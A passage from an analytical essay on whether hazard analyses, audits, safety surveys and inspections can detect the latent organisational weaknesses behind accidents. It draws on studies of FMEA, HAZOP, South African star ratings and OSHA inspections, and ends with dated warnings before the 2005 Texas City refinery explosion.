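Only 39% of the pilots returned the questionnaire, and they answered after the accident. Hindsight may have influenced some answers, such as the view, held by 69%, that flaps 30 made it easier to touch down in the right place. Hindsight can't have influenced flight data recorded before the accident. Qantas's recorders flagged aircraft that were too fast in the last 50 feet before landing. The ATSB found that the rate of these alerts rose from 8.5 per 1,000 flights in 1994–96 to 11.5 in 1997–99. If the flights were independent, chance would produce such a large difference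 less than one time in a thousand. Qantas suggested that weather might explain the increase, but the investigators thought it unlikely that the weather had changed just when the procedure did and then stayed that way.

This is probably the best evidence that the new procedure changed how pilots landed, because it doesn't depend on anybody's memory. But the accident influenced the choice of data, since the investigators examined only two of the 40 kinds of event Qantas monitored, both about approach speed. An increase in fast approaches is also not the same as an increase in overruns, since almost all of these flights presumably landed safely.

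Qantas had collected the data but had not noticed the increase. CASA was unlikely to have found the underlying weaknesses either. Its inspectors had fallen well behind on their planned checks of Qantas's flight operations in 1998 and 1999. But the ATSB concluded that more checks of the same type would probably not have helped, because they examined the system's end products rather than how the airline assessed risks.

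## Do hazard analyses made in advance find the flaws that later cause harm?

One of the weaknesses behind the Bangkok overrun was that Qantas had no formal way to assess the risks of a new procedure. Many formal methods exist for this. A hazard analysis is a structured attempt to list in advance how a system could fail. It tests fairly directly whether people can find latent conditions, because no participant knows which accident is coming.

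### How a failure mode and effects analysis works

The best-known method in hospitals is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which was already common in the aerospace and car industries. In radiotherapy, for example, 48 of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) used it. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps:

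1. Choose a process, usually a dangerous one.
2. Assemble a team from several professions.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart, and list how each step could fail, why, and with what effect.
4. Score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and detectability, and multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number".
5. Recommend changes that would reduce the risk.

A high detectability score means staff would probably not notice the failure in time. The example below uses invented scores for gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys.

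| Step | Possible failure | Severity | Frequency | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe | Doctor orders too much for a patient with weak kidneys | 7 | 5 | 6 | 210 |
| Give | Nurse misses a dose | 5 | 8 | 4 | 160 |
| Monitor | Nobody acts on a high blood level | 8 | 4 | 5 | 160 |

The team would address the prescribing error first and treat the other two as equally urgent. The list is meant to find flaws and the scores to rank them, so the two need separate tests.

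### What two hospital teams left out

In 2009, two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust did separate failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) on the antibiotics gentamicin and vancomycin. Shebl and her colleagues then checked the results. The teams understood the process well. A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing ward pharmacists recorded the same main steps they had.

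Their lists of failures were less complete. The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were missed doses, like the one in the invented example, and in the remaining two a doctor had prescribed the wrong route for the drug. With so few incidents, the true share could be from about 39% to 77%.

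The 59% also depends heavily on one omission. If the teams had listed missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often, they would have covered 20 of the 22 incidents, or 91%. The incidents came from the three years before the analysis, so Shebl and colleagues were testing what the teams remembered or could work out, not whether they could foresee anything new. Anyone who had searched the database first would have found missed doses there. Shebl and colleagues therefore recommend that teams consult incident reports and audits as well as their own experience.

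None of the incidents that matched an item on the lists had caused more than minor harm, so the study is evidence about everyday errors. It can't show whether the teams would have listed the rare combinations of failures that kill patients.

### Do separate teams find the same hazards?

Researchers can also compare the lists of two teams that analysed the same system, without needing any incidents. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) did this at a London service whose pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group of five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours. A matched group of five spent two hours on a method in which facilitators went through the process asking "what if" questions.

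The FMEA group found 72 risks and the "what if" group found 61. Only 16 of the 72 fully matched a risk on the other list, and another 14 partly matched. The groups did not agree any better on the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work. The "what if" group partly identified five of these and missed seven, including the risk of recording the wrong dose.

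The overlap between two lists makes it possible to estimate how many risks both groups missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one group found about a third of the items on the other group's list, it probably found about a third of everything there was to find. In its simplest form:

estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) ÷ items on both

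Potts and colleagues counted partial matches as half and estimated that there were about 190 risks in total. The two groups together had found roughly 110 of them.

This estimate assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. If some are obvious, both groups will list them, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The count also depends on wording. One group listed a patient's failure to receive an invitation as one risk and the other listed it as two, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first about which risks matched.

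Teams with more time may agree much better. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the assessment, both contractors had listed 22 of the 56 hazards that either had found. By the end, both had listed 35 of 46, and each had found more than 85% of all the hazards, according to a capture–recapture estimate. Each contractor had by then spent about 350 hours on the early safety work. Part of the improvement may be due to a different auditor matching the lists the second time. Some of the hazards that only one contractor had listed were ordinary, such as excessive vibration and poor ventilation.

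High agreement between the groups doesn't prove that their lists are complete, because both may have overlooked the same hazards. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations at the warfarin service had identified as a major problem. Neither group mentioned the safe handling of needles or possible mismatches between a patient's paper and electronic records. Both groups had worked from the same diagram, which covered only the steps under the service's own control. The estimate of 190 risks can't include hazards outside that diagram, because neither group was searching for them.

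### Weaknesses in equipment and in management

Work on chemical plants suggests that hazard analyses are worst at finding the organisational weaknesses that Reason cared about most. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish plants, added 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing factors four common methods would have identified beforehand. The methods included FMEA and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the temperature or pressure were too high.

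| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to identify management problems mostly in general terms, without the details that mattered in a particular incident. A general finding, such as that training could be better, would not help a manager much, because the manager probably knows it already.

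These percentages may be too high. Nobody had applied the methods to the plants before the incidents, so the evaluators decided afterwards what an analysis would have found. Like Fischhoff's students, they already knew what had happened.

An earlier study, Suokas's 1985 dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, avoided this problem by using real analyses. Suokas had analysts study the same object independently and compared their results with actual accidents. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of three experiments, the analysts agreed completely on the hazards. But agreement fell to as low as 50% when Suokas included the events that could lead to an accident and what he called determining factors, constant pitfalls much like latent conditions.

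*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes in detail what several methods found at a small Danish plant that distilled methanol, a flammable and poisonous liquid. A HAZOP of the design led to 12 changes. The team then examined each step of the operating procedure for possible mistakes and made 23 more. A twenty-minute check against a list drawn from some 2,000 past accidents revealed another hazard. When the plant started up, the engineers still recorded 20 problems, although many were ordinary faults such as leaking joints.

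The most serious of the 20 concerned the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel. A single fault in the controller could open it at any time and release boiling methanol, which violated the team's main safety rule that no single equipment failure should release liquid. The team had noted the problem during the design work, but the sheet that assigned the follow-up was ambiguous, and some partial remedies made the problem look solved. State Rail similarly lost track of its instructor's letter about the Tangara pedal. A study that only compared lists would count the valve as a success for hazard analysis, because the team had noted the problem.

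The team had also considered whether the product might freeze and block the condenser, but they underestimated the risk. They decided it was not serious because they expected the cooling water to stay above the product's freezing point. The water was sometimes colder than they expected, and the condenser blocked more often than they had thought it would.

Repeating an analysis seems to help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examined oil and gas facilities in Indonesia and found that teams became better at identifying safeguards when they revised their HAZOPs over the years. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing a system again after each safety change, and doing so might have exposed the valve sooner.

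### Do the scores put hazards in the right order?

FMEA calculates a risk priority number by multiplying scores, which show that one failure is worse or more frequent than another but not by how much. The result is therefore not equivalent to the repair rule's p × L, the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. On the scale that the hospital teams used, a frequency of 5 meant one occurrence every six months and a frequency of 9 meant one every three or four days. A failure scored 9 is thus about 50 times as frequent as one scored 5, but if their other scores are equal, its risk priority number is only 80% higher.

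Small disagreements can also change the order. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures that both score 192, one as 3 × 8 × 8 and the other as 8 × 3 × 8. Adding one point for severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a training seminar on radiotherapy. The group that analysed treatments inside the skull gave 48 to an inaccurate outline of the area to be treated and 45 to the wrong device for holding the patient still. They used five-point scales, so the scores must have been 4, 4 and 3 for the first and 5, 3 and 3 for the second. Raising either 3 in the second by one point would have reversed the order.

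Better arithmetic wouldn't help if the judgements behind the scores were poor. The two military contractors assigned the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Some of these differences were legitimate, since one design used more toxic materials. But the contractors disagreed even though they were experienced safety engineers and severity is probably easier to judge than frequency.

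The hospital teams' scores also differed from the trust's records. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected about one a year. They could both be right if the teams were estimating errors and the staff were estimating reports, because hospital staff report few of the things that go wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a reporting system captured about 6% of the adverse events that a review of patients' records found, and another in which spontaneous reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors. If staff report 6% of a certain error, one report a year means about 17 errors; if they report 1%, it means 100, or one every three or four days. The teams gave exactly that frequency to a failure whose counterpart in the database was rated "rare".

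The teams also gave most failures a severity score of 5 to 7, while the reported incidents had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effect of each failure. If so, multiplying severity by frequency exaggerates the risk, because it combines the harm from the worst case with the frequency of all cases. A missed dose may happen every week but seriously harm a patient only once in ten years. The repair rule requires the frequency of serious harm, and ward staff have much less experience to estimate that from.

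These studies show that expert scores are inconsistent, but not how far the scores are from the true risks, which nobody knew. An analyst could make the judgements easier to check by replacing scores with estimates such as "twice a year, with serious harm in one case in 500". Colleagues could then compare the estimated frequency with a month of direct observation, even if the rate of serious harm remained a guess.

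### Why hits are not enough

A team could have covered all 22 incidents at the NHS trust by listing every failure it could imagine, so researchers need to count false alarms as well as hits. Taylor and colleagues distinguish a list's completeness, the share of real risks it includes, from its discrimination, the share of listed risks that are real.

Pilots make small mistakes often enough for researchers to compare predicted errors with actual ones. *Predicting pilot error on the flight deck*, by Stanton and colleagues, describes a test of the Human Error Template, a method for predicting errors that a cockpit's design encourages. A confusing control is a latent condition, so this comes close to testing whether analysts can recognise one by predicting the mistakes it will cause. Analysts used the template and three other methods to predict pilots' errors during an approach and landing, and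 the template gave the most accurate predictions. Pooling the predictions of several analysts who used different methods gave better results than any of the other three methods, but not better than the template.

To see why pooling may not help more, suppose there are 100 possible errors in a landing and pilots in a simulator make 20 of them.

| Who makes the list | Hits (out of 20) | False alarms (out of 80) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
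|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 14 | 8 | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Two analysts, lists combined | 17 | 15 | 85% | 19% | 4.5 |
| Someone who lists everything | 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The second analyst adds three hits and seven false alarms, so the combined list misses fewer errors, but each warning on it is weaker evidence that the error will occur. A list of every possible error would miss none, but it would give no information about which ones to expect.

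False alarms are much harder to identify when accidents are rare. A listed hazard that has never caused harm may be imaginary, it may be real but rare, or somebody may have fixed it because it was listed. The warning about the Tangara pedal would have looked like a false alarm for about fourteen years to anyone who judged it by the accident record.

False alarms matter less when they are easy to act on. At the Danish plant, the team moved a splash trap to protect a glass window from breaking. Taylor and colleagues thought there was probably no danger, but the plant was still being designed, and the change took less than a minute with a pencil and eraser. An analysis of a new design can therefore be useful even if it raises many false alarms. In a working plant or hospital, where each change may mean new equipment or retraining, a list of 190 risks is of little use unless somebody can rank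 them.

### Rehearsals in real hospital units

Hospitals can also look for flaws by rehearsing. Staff treat a simulated patient in the real unit, and observers record the problems they find, often as "latent safety threats". A rehearsal depends less on imagination than a meeting does. If a piece of equipment doesn't fit through a door, the staff will find out when they try to move it. The tests of the Tangara pedal with heavy volunteers worked the same way. But a rehearsal can reveal only flaws that affect the scenario staff rehearse.

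*Documentation framework for healthcare simulation quality improvement activities* describes a testing team that ran such simulations in a hospital and scored the risks with a version of FMEA. The team reported the risks to the hospital's leaders but was not responsible for fixing them. The number of threats in such a report is evidence that simulations find flaws. Whether patients are safer depends on which threats the leaders remove and how much harm those threats would have caused.

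Potts and colleagues point out that it would be hard to separate the effect of a hazard analysis from everything else that changes in a hospital. Chance can also hide the effect. If a unit seriously harms about ten patients a year and the repairs made after a rehearsal prevent two of these cases, the improvement is smaller than the ordinary year-to-year variation of about three. One unit's figures before and after a rehearsal would therefore be weak evidence of whether the repairs worked. Hospitals could get a better answer by rehearsing in many units in a random order and comparing the units that had already made their repairs with those still waiting.

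### A method built on two past failures

Clegg, Robinson and colleagues (2017), in *Applying organizational psychology as a design science*, propose a more ambitious approach called PreMiSTS ("predicting malfunctions in socio-technical systems"). Its users would start with inquiries into past failures, choose measurable warning signs, and ask experts in the field to review them. They would then combine the signs into a model, collect data from every comparable site and send inspectors to the 5% or 10% of sites with the highest predicted risk.

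The paper illustrates the early stages with two British cases: the neglect of patients at the Mid Staffordshire hospital between 2005 and 2009, and a train derailment at Grayrigg in 2007 that killed one person. The train derailed on faulty points, the movable rails where tracks join, after a manager forgot an inspection. Clegg and his co-authors list fifteen local factors at Grayrigg, including high staff turnover, missed inspections and restricted access to the track. They suggest that accidents are more likely where several such conditions coincide, for example fast trains, risky points, short staffing and low morale.

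These conditions are plausible, but the two cases can't show that they predict accidents. The paper has no data on how many other track sections had high turnover or missed inspections in 2007, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it. Combining the factors makes it even easier to fit past accidents. If each of the fifteen factors were present on half of all track sections, independently of the others, only one section in 32,768 would have all fifteen. A model that required all of them would pick out Grayrigg and almost no other section, even if none of the factors had anything to do with derailments.

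Clegg and colleagues recognise that their propositions may seem obvious in hindsight. They argue that the propositions can't have been obvious beforehand, because such accidents keep happening without warning. But people may also fail to foresee an accident because the same conditions exist in many places where nothing goes wrong. The larger gap, which Clegg and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody had yet tried the method in a real organisation.

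The paper proposes a test in which inspectors would visit the high-risk sites and an equal number of others, and the researchers would count hits, false alarms and misses. They would have to interpret the misses carefully. Suppose there are 1,000 track sections, and inspectors visit the 50 with the highest predicted risk and 50 others chosen at random. They find serious problems at 20 of the high-risk sections and 5 of the others. The high-risk sections are four times as likely to have problems, but the model has still missed most of the bad sections. Finding 5 out of 50 implies about 95 bad sections among the 950 that the model did not select, so it selected only 20 out of roughly 115.

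The inspectors should also not know which sections the model has selected. The test would measure success by the problems inspectors find. Since the model's warning signs include missed inspections and poor working practices, inspectors might simply find the same weaknesses again. A high hit rate would show that an organisation can use data it already has to send inspectors to badly run sites. That would be useful, but it would not show that those sites have more accidents.

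## Do audits, surveys and inspections show which organisations will have accidents?

Sending inspectors to badly run sites prevents accidents only if those sites are where accidents happen. Reason's 1990 test for the pathogen idea also required general indicators of an organisation's health that are clearly connected with its accidents. Companies and regulators have used staff surveys, audits and inspections to assess that health, and researchers have compared some of them with injury records.

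### Tripod Delta

Reason helped to build one such indicator himself. In 1986 the oil company Shell started a research programme on human error at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, where Reason worked with Patrick Hudson, Willem Wagenaar and Jop Groeneweg. One result was Tripod Delta, a staff survey described by Cambon, Guarnieri and Groeneweg (2006), in *Towards a new tool for measuring Safety Management Systems performance*. It scores a site on eleven general failure types, which the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) defines roughly as follows:

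| General failure type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Design | Poorly designed plant or equipment |
| Hardware | Tools in bad condition or unavailable |
| Procedures | Instructions that are unclear, missing or incomplete |
| Error-enforcing conditions | Surroundings that make mistakes more likely |
| Housekeeping | An untidy or dirty workplace |
| Training | Too little training or experience |
| Incompatible goals | Safety loses out to deadlines or budgets |
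| Communication | Poor or missing contact between departments or people |
| Organisation | Badly managed projects or company |
| Maintenance management | Badly planned or documented maintenance |
| Defences | Too little protection once something has gone wrong |

Staff anonymously answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each type. The questions cover recent, checkable experiences, such as whether the employee has gone to a meeting in the past four weeks that was not held. Several answers of this sort suggest that communication is poor, even though a cancelled meeting is not dangerous. The assessor calculates the percentage of desirable answers for each type and compares it with the results of similar organisations. A final score of 70 puts the site among the best 30% in its industry. The eleven scores form the site's profile, and managers are supposed to start with the types that score below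 average.

The scores compare sites with one another, so they could help to rank sites but could not forecast how many accidents each site will have. If a whole industry neglects maintenance, a typical site still scores about 50.

Surveys are also imprecise when few people answer. In the encyclopaedia's sample questionnaire on communication, if one person gives 12 desirable answers out of 20 instead of 10, the organisation moves from about the 50th percentile to about the 69th. The article recommends averaging the answers of many employees, which would reduce this problem. The questionnaire's answer key oddly treats a suggestion box as a bad sign and areas too noisy for conversation as a good one. The article explains neither, and the second may be a misprint.

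According to the encyclopaedia, "extensive validation tests" have shown that each question indicates its failure type. That would make the survey a good measure of communication or training, but its link with accidents would still need a separate test. Cambon and colleagues write that field studies have shown the failure types to be valid for all industrial applications. Their source is a book by Groeneweg, who helped to develop the method and is one of the paper's three authors. Neither the encyclopaedia nor the paper gives accident rates for sites with good and bad profiles.

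The encyclopaedia article compares two example organisations. One is tidy and well equipped but has poor procedures and conflicting goals, while the other is average on everything. It concludes that the second is safer "according to the accident causation model". But Reason's test was supposed to check that model, so only accident records could show which organisation is safer.

### Stars for safe mines

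Audits have a longer record than Tripod Delta, and outsiders have compared their results with deaths and injuries. Cambon and colleagues distinguish auditing how a safety system looks on paper from assessing how it affects daily work. The difference can be large. State Rail's hazard register, for example, may have existed only in the description its regulator accepted. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, notes that a textile factory in Karachi received a respected certificate three weeks before a fire killed at least 262 workers behind locked exits and barred windows.

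Such cases show that auditors can miss obvious dangers. To find out how often they do, researchers need ratings and accident records for many organisations, and South African mining provided both. In the 1980s many of its mines used a rating system in which auditors awarded up to five stars. Supporters of the system cited individual successes. Jefferies (1983), in *The International Mine Safety Rating System*, quoted a mine manager who credited work towards the award with an 87% drop in disabling injuries and a 40% rise in output.

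Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, found no evidence that the country's gold and coal mines had become safer over the previous decade. Reported injuries had dropped rapidly, but death rates had stayed the same. According to Hedlund, they thought it more likely that mines were reporting fewer of their injuries, and that the rating system had encouraged this. A mine can record an injured man as fit for light duties, but a death is much harder to conceal. The industry objected, and Wagner (1988), in *Discussion*, complained that a casual reader would get the impression that the mines were deliberately misinforming the public.

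In a second paper the same year, Eisner and Leger compared mines' stars with their accident rates and found no correlation. Hedlund thinks this proves less than it seems to, because most of the mines had four or five stars by then, which Eisner and Leger called "star-saturation". When nearly every mine has a high rating, a test may find no correlation even if the rating system is good. Stephen Guastello's 1991 analysis of mines and factories in three regions also found no effect, but Hedlund makes the same objection to it, and Guastello later withdrew the significance tests.

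The saturation helps explain the statistical results, but it does less to justify the star ratings, because mine managers and regulators who used them in the 1980s had to use them as they were. A public commission reported in 1995 that very large disasters had continued at mines with high ratings, and it found no reason to encourage such rating systems.

### Five stars in manufacturing

Hedlund tested a similar system in South African factories. Auditors from NOSA, a national safety association, scored about 300 items, down to the permitted height of a stack of goods. A company's star rating depended on both its audit score and its own injury rate. To get five stars, it needed at least 91% of the available points and no more than about one lost-time injury a year per 100 full-time workers.

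Hedlund wrote to 399 manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999, and received 234 usable replies. He counted only deaths and permanently disabling injuries, because companies find these harder to hide. The figures below are yearly rates per 10,000 workers. "Noscar" was an award above five stars.

| Rating | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
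| Four stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Noscar | 0 | 2.43 |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |

Hedlund concluded that the stars are a "sound although imperfect" predictor, but the imperfection is considerable. Four-star companies had more deaths than those with fewer stars, and five-star companies had more disabling injuries than those with four. Workers at companies with four stars or fewer made up 48% of the sample but suffered 69% of the deaths, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

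Even that figure makes the ratings look better than they are, because the rules barred any company with a fatal injury from entering the Noscar contest and took the award away from any holder that had one. These rules partly explain the absence of deaths in that group. The remaining companies had 29 deaths, compared with about 32 expected from the national rate. Injuries were also part of the criteria for ordinary stars, so some of the link between stars and serious injuries may only reflect a correlation between different measures of a company's injuries.

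The study also doesn't show whether ratings predict later injuries, because Hedlund compared ratings and injuries from the same three years. When a company had skipped an audit, he sometimes used its rating from a later year. He had good reason to fill these gaps, because companies could let their rating lapse after an accident, and leaving out the unrated years would have removed some of the accidents most relevant to the test. He describes a safety officer who hid the deaths of two contractors from the auditors this way.

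Hedlund also asked companies whether they could hide a sensitive safety problem from an auditor, and most said no. Those that said yes were more likely to agree that safety works only until people are busy. Their ratings were not significantly lower, however, so the auditors apparently had trouble recognising the companies they most needed to find.

Rated companies as a group had 74% fewer disabling injuries than the national rate would predict, but only 23% fewer deaths. Hedlund suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate or that deaths have different causes from other injuries. Under-reporting might also explain part of the gap, as Eisner and Leger suspected in the mines. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that cared more about safety may have been more likely to do so. There is little evidence from other audits either. Hedlund cites a 2010 review by Robson and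 Bigelow that found only one study, Eisner and Leger's, that had statistically tested whether such audits measure what they are supposed to.

### Surveys taken before and after injuries

The order of events matters in every comparison of safe and unsafe companies. Reason described Kjellén's comparison in a single sentence and did not say whether Kjellén measured top management's concern with safety before or after the accidents that led to a company being classed as unsafe. If he measured it afterwards, the accidents could have changed what managers did or what employees thought of their managers.

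Psychologists have studied this problem most closely through surveys of safety climate, employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety. A typical survey asks whether managers act quickly on hazards or ignore them when work is behind schedule. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies of people's characteristics and working conditions. Of the factors examined, a work group's safety climate was the most strongly associated with accidents and injuries.

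Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted them before it. Safety climate scores predicted later injuries, but less well than past injuries predicted the scores. The scores also predicted later injuries less well in studies that counted injuries over a longer period. Some surveys exaggerated the association because they included questions that did not measure safety climate.

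An injury could itself change the survey answers, because an employee whose colleague lost a finger last month has a new reason to doubt that managers care about safety. Suppose 200 sites all have the same 30% chance of a serious injury each year, and 60 of them had one last year. If half of those 60 now get a poor survey result, compared with 20% of the other 140, the survey will seem to identify the more dangerous sites even though all 200 have the same risk.

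| Survey result | Sites | Had an injury last year | Expected to have one next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 58 | 30 (52%) | 30% |
| Good | 142 | 30 (21%) | 30% |

Climate has no effect on risk in this example, but comparing the survey with last year's injuries would suggest that a poor climate more than doubles it. Real sites differ in risk, so a climate survey can help predict future injuries even when past injuries shape the answers. But a manager might then learn as much from the injury log, which costs less than a survey. To be worth the extra cost, the survey should predict next year's injuries better than last year's injuries alone do.

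Even if survey scores do predict later injury rates, the link may be too weak to be much use for judging a single site. For example, if the two were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.2, a site with a below-average score would have about a 56% chance of an above-average injury rate, compared with 50% for a site picked at random. That difference could help a company with hundreds of sites decide where to look first, but it would be a poor reason to replace a particular manager.

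### Inspections assigned at random

Inspectors usually visit workplaces after something has gone wrong, which makes their effect hard to measure. A site that averages two serious injuries a year will have five or more about once in 19 years by chance. If an inspector arrives after such a year, injuries will probably fall the next year even if the inspection has no effect.

Random assignment removes this problem. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the cost fell by more than the injury rate,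 the benefit was probably not confined to minor injuries.

This is much stronger evidence than Hedlund's that an outside check makes workplaces safer, but it doesn't show that inspectors can tell which workplaces will have injuries. The inspectors may have found the hazards that would have caused injuries, or the visit may have frightened managers into paying attention. An inspector's findings would also be hard to test as predictions, because the employer normally has to fix a dangerous machine once the inspector has found it.

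Prediction helps with the separate task of choosing where to send inspectors. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead.

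In terms of the repair rule, they were predicting p × s, the injuries a visit would prevent, rather than just p, the injuries that would happen without one. The two can differ because a workplace may have many injuries that an inspector could do little to prevent.

This is probably the best evidence that someone can usefully rank workplaces by danger before people get hurt. But it gives Reason's idea limited support, because a forecaster can rank workplaces by their past injuries without knowing anything about their latent conditions. The workplaces in the OSHA programme also had plenty of injuries to learn from. If 2.4 injuries were 9% of the total, a typical workplace would have had about 27 in five years.

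### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

A chemical plant may never have a major explosion, so nobody can rank plants by how many they have had. Companies often count ordinary injuries instead. According to INGAA (2024), a trade association for American gas pipeline companies, the recordable injury rate has remained the dominant measure because it is well established and easy to standardise. The same report calls it "highly problematic" to rely mainly on such figures when judging how safe a contractor is. *Indicator blues*, published by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, states that indicators of personal injury have "little or no relationship with major accident risk".

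A survey that predicts back injuries may not predict runway accidents, partly because different flaws can cause them. Qantas's training for wet runways had no bearing on whether baggage handlers hurt their backs, and nobody could have told from a drop in back injuries whether a 747 was more or less likely to leave the runway. Some weaknesses, such as managers who ignore bad news, could plausibly cause both, but the survey would still need to be tested separately against runway accidents.

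If a safety survey correlates weakly with injuries, and injuries correlate weakly with disasters, it does not follow that the survey predicts disasters. If both correlations are 0.2, the correlation between the survey and disasters could be anywhere from −0.92 to 1.

Testing the link with disasters directly takes far more data than most industries can supply. As Hedlund notes, the chance variation in a count of rare events is about the square root of the expected number, so detecting a real difference takes many events. Suppose that plants with good audit scores have one major accident per 1,000 years of operation and plants with bad scores have two. Researchers would need to observe enough plants to expect about 25 accidents in the good group and 50 in the bad one to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level.

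| Outcome | Yearly rate at a good plant | Yearly rate at a bad plant | Observation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injury | 5 | 10 | 5 plants of each kind for 1 year |
| Major accident | 0.001 | 0.002 | 500 plants of each kind for about 49 years |

These figures assume that plants with the same score have the same risk. In reality their risks differ, so the true requirements would be higher. Most of the plants would also change their managers, equipment and staff several times over 49 years, so the original audit scores would mean little by the end.

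The safest systems require even longer periods. *Prospective survey results* quotes the safety scientist Andrew Hale, who observed that we would have to wait too long to prove whether a failure happens once in 100,000 years or once in 10,000. By a rule of thumb that Hedlund also uses, if no accident has happened in N years of operation, we can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below 3 ÷ N. To rule out a yearly rate of one in 10,000, an industry would therefore need 30,000 accident-free years of operation, which would take 100 plants three centuries.

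Long periods without disasters make it harder to tell whether a safety survey can predict them. The US National Academies describe a series of offshore disasters that ended in 1989, followed by about twenty years without another until the Montara blowout off Australia in 2009 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. A company that adopted a new survey in 1990 could have used it for two decades without a disaster of this kind to check the results against. If the company's injuries fell during that time, it could easily have believed that the survey worked.

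Safety awards can also be falsely reassuring. In the International Transport Forum's *Jousting with Dragons* (2017), a speaker recalled serving in four fighter squadrons that had all won safety awards before having eight fatal accidents between them. Without figures for other squadrons, however, this is not evidence that awards are useless.

A more promising approach is to count events that are much more common than disasters but can lead to them, such as gas leaks on an oil platform. *Building Safety indicators* recommends that industry rely more on indicators of major hazards and less on those of personal safety. Qantas's alerts for fast approaches recorded events that can lead to an accident. At 11.5 alerts per 1,000 flights, an airline with 50,000 flights a year would have about 575 alerts, enough to notice an increase of a third within a year. There is also a physical reason to expect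 a link with overruns, because a faster landing needs more runway. But the alerts covered only one route to an accident, and could not have shown Qantas that its pilots were unsure what a contaminated runway was.

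## What do accidents with recorded warnings show?

Before the Bangkok overrun, Qantas's flight data contained a warning that nobody at the airline noticed. Official reports on several American accidents describe warnings that people did notice, and give their dates. Because these warnings came before the accidents, knowing the outcome can't have influenced them, though it probably influenced which ones investigators chose to quote.

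### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit after a shutdown. They pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for several hours while none flowed out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen workers died and 180 other people suffered injuries, many of them in or near work trailers close to the stack. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated, and CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) includes these earlier warnings:

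| Date | Who gave the warning | What they wrote or said | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Refinery managers | Without significant improvement, a worker would die within three to four years | Forecasting |
| August 2002 | A study team appointed by the site director | "Serious concerns" about a major incident, after more than 80 leaks of hydrocarbons in two years | Finding |
| September 2004 | Presentation to BP's refining leaders | Texas City was a high-risk site | Ranking |
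| 21 January 2005 | Telos, a safety consultancy | Poor equipment, too few staff, too little training | Finding |
| 20 February 2005 | The site's safety manager | "On the verge of something bigger happening" | Forecasting |
| 15 March 2005 | The site's safety plan | The refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Forecasting |

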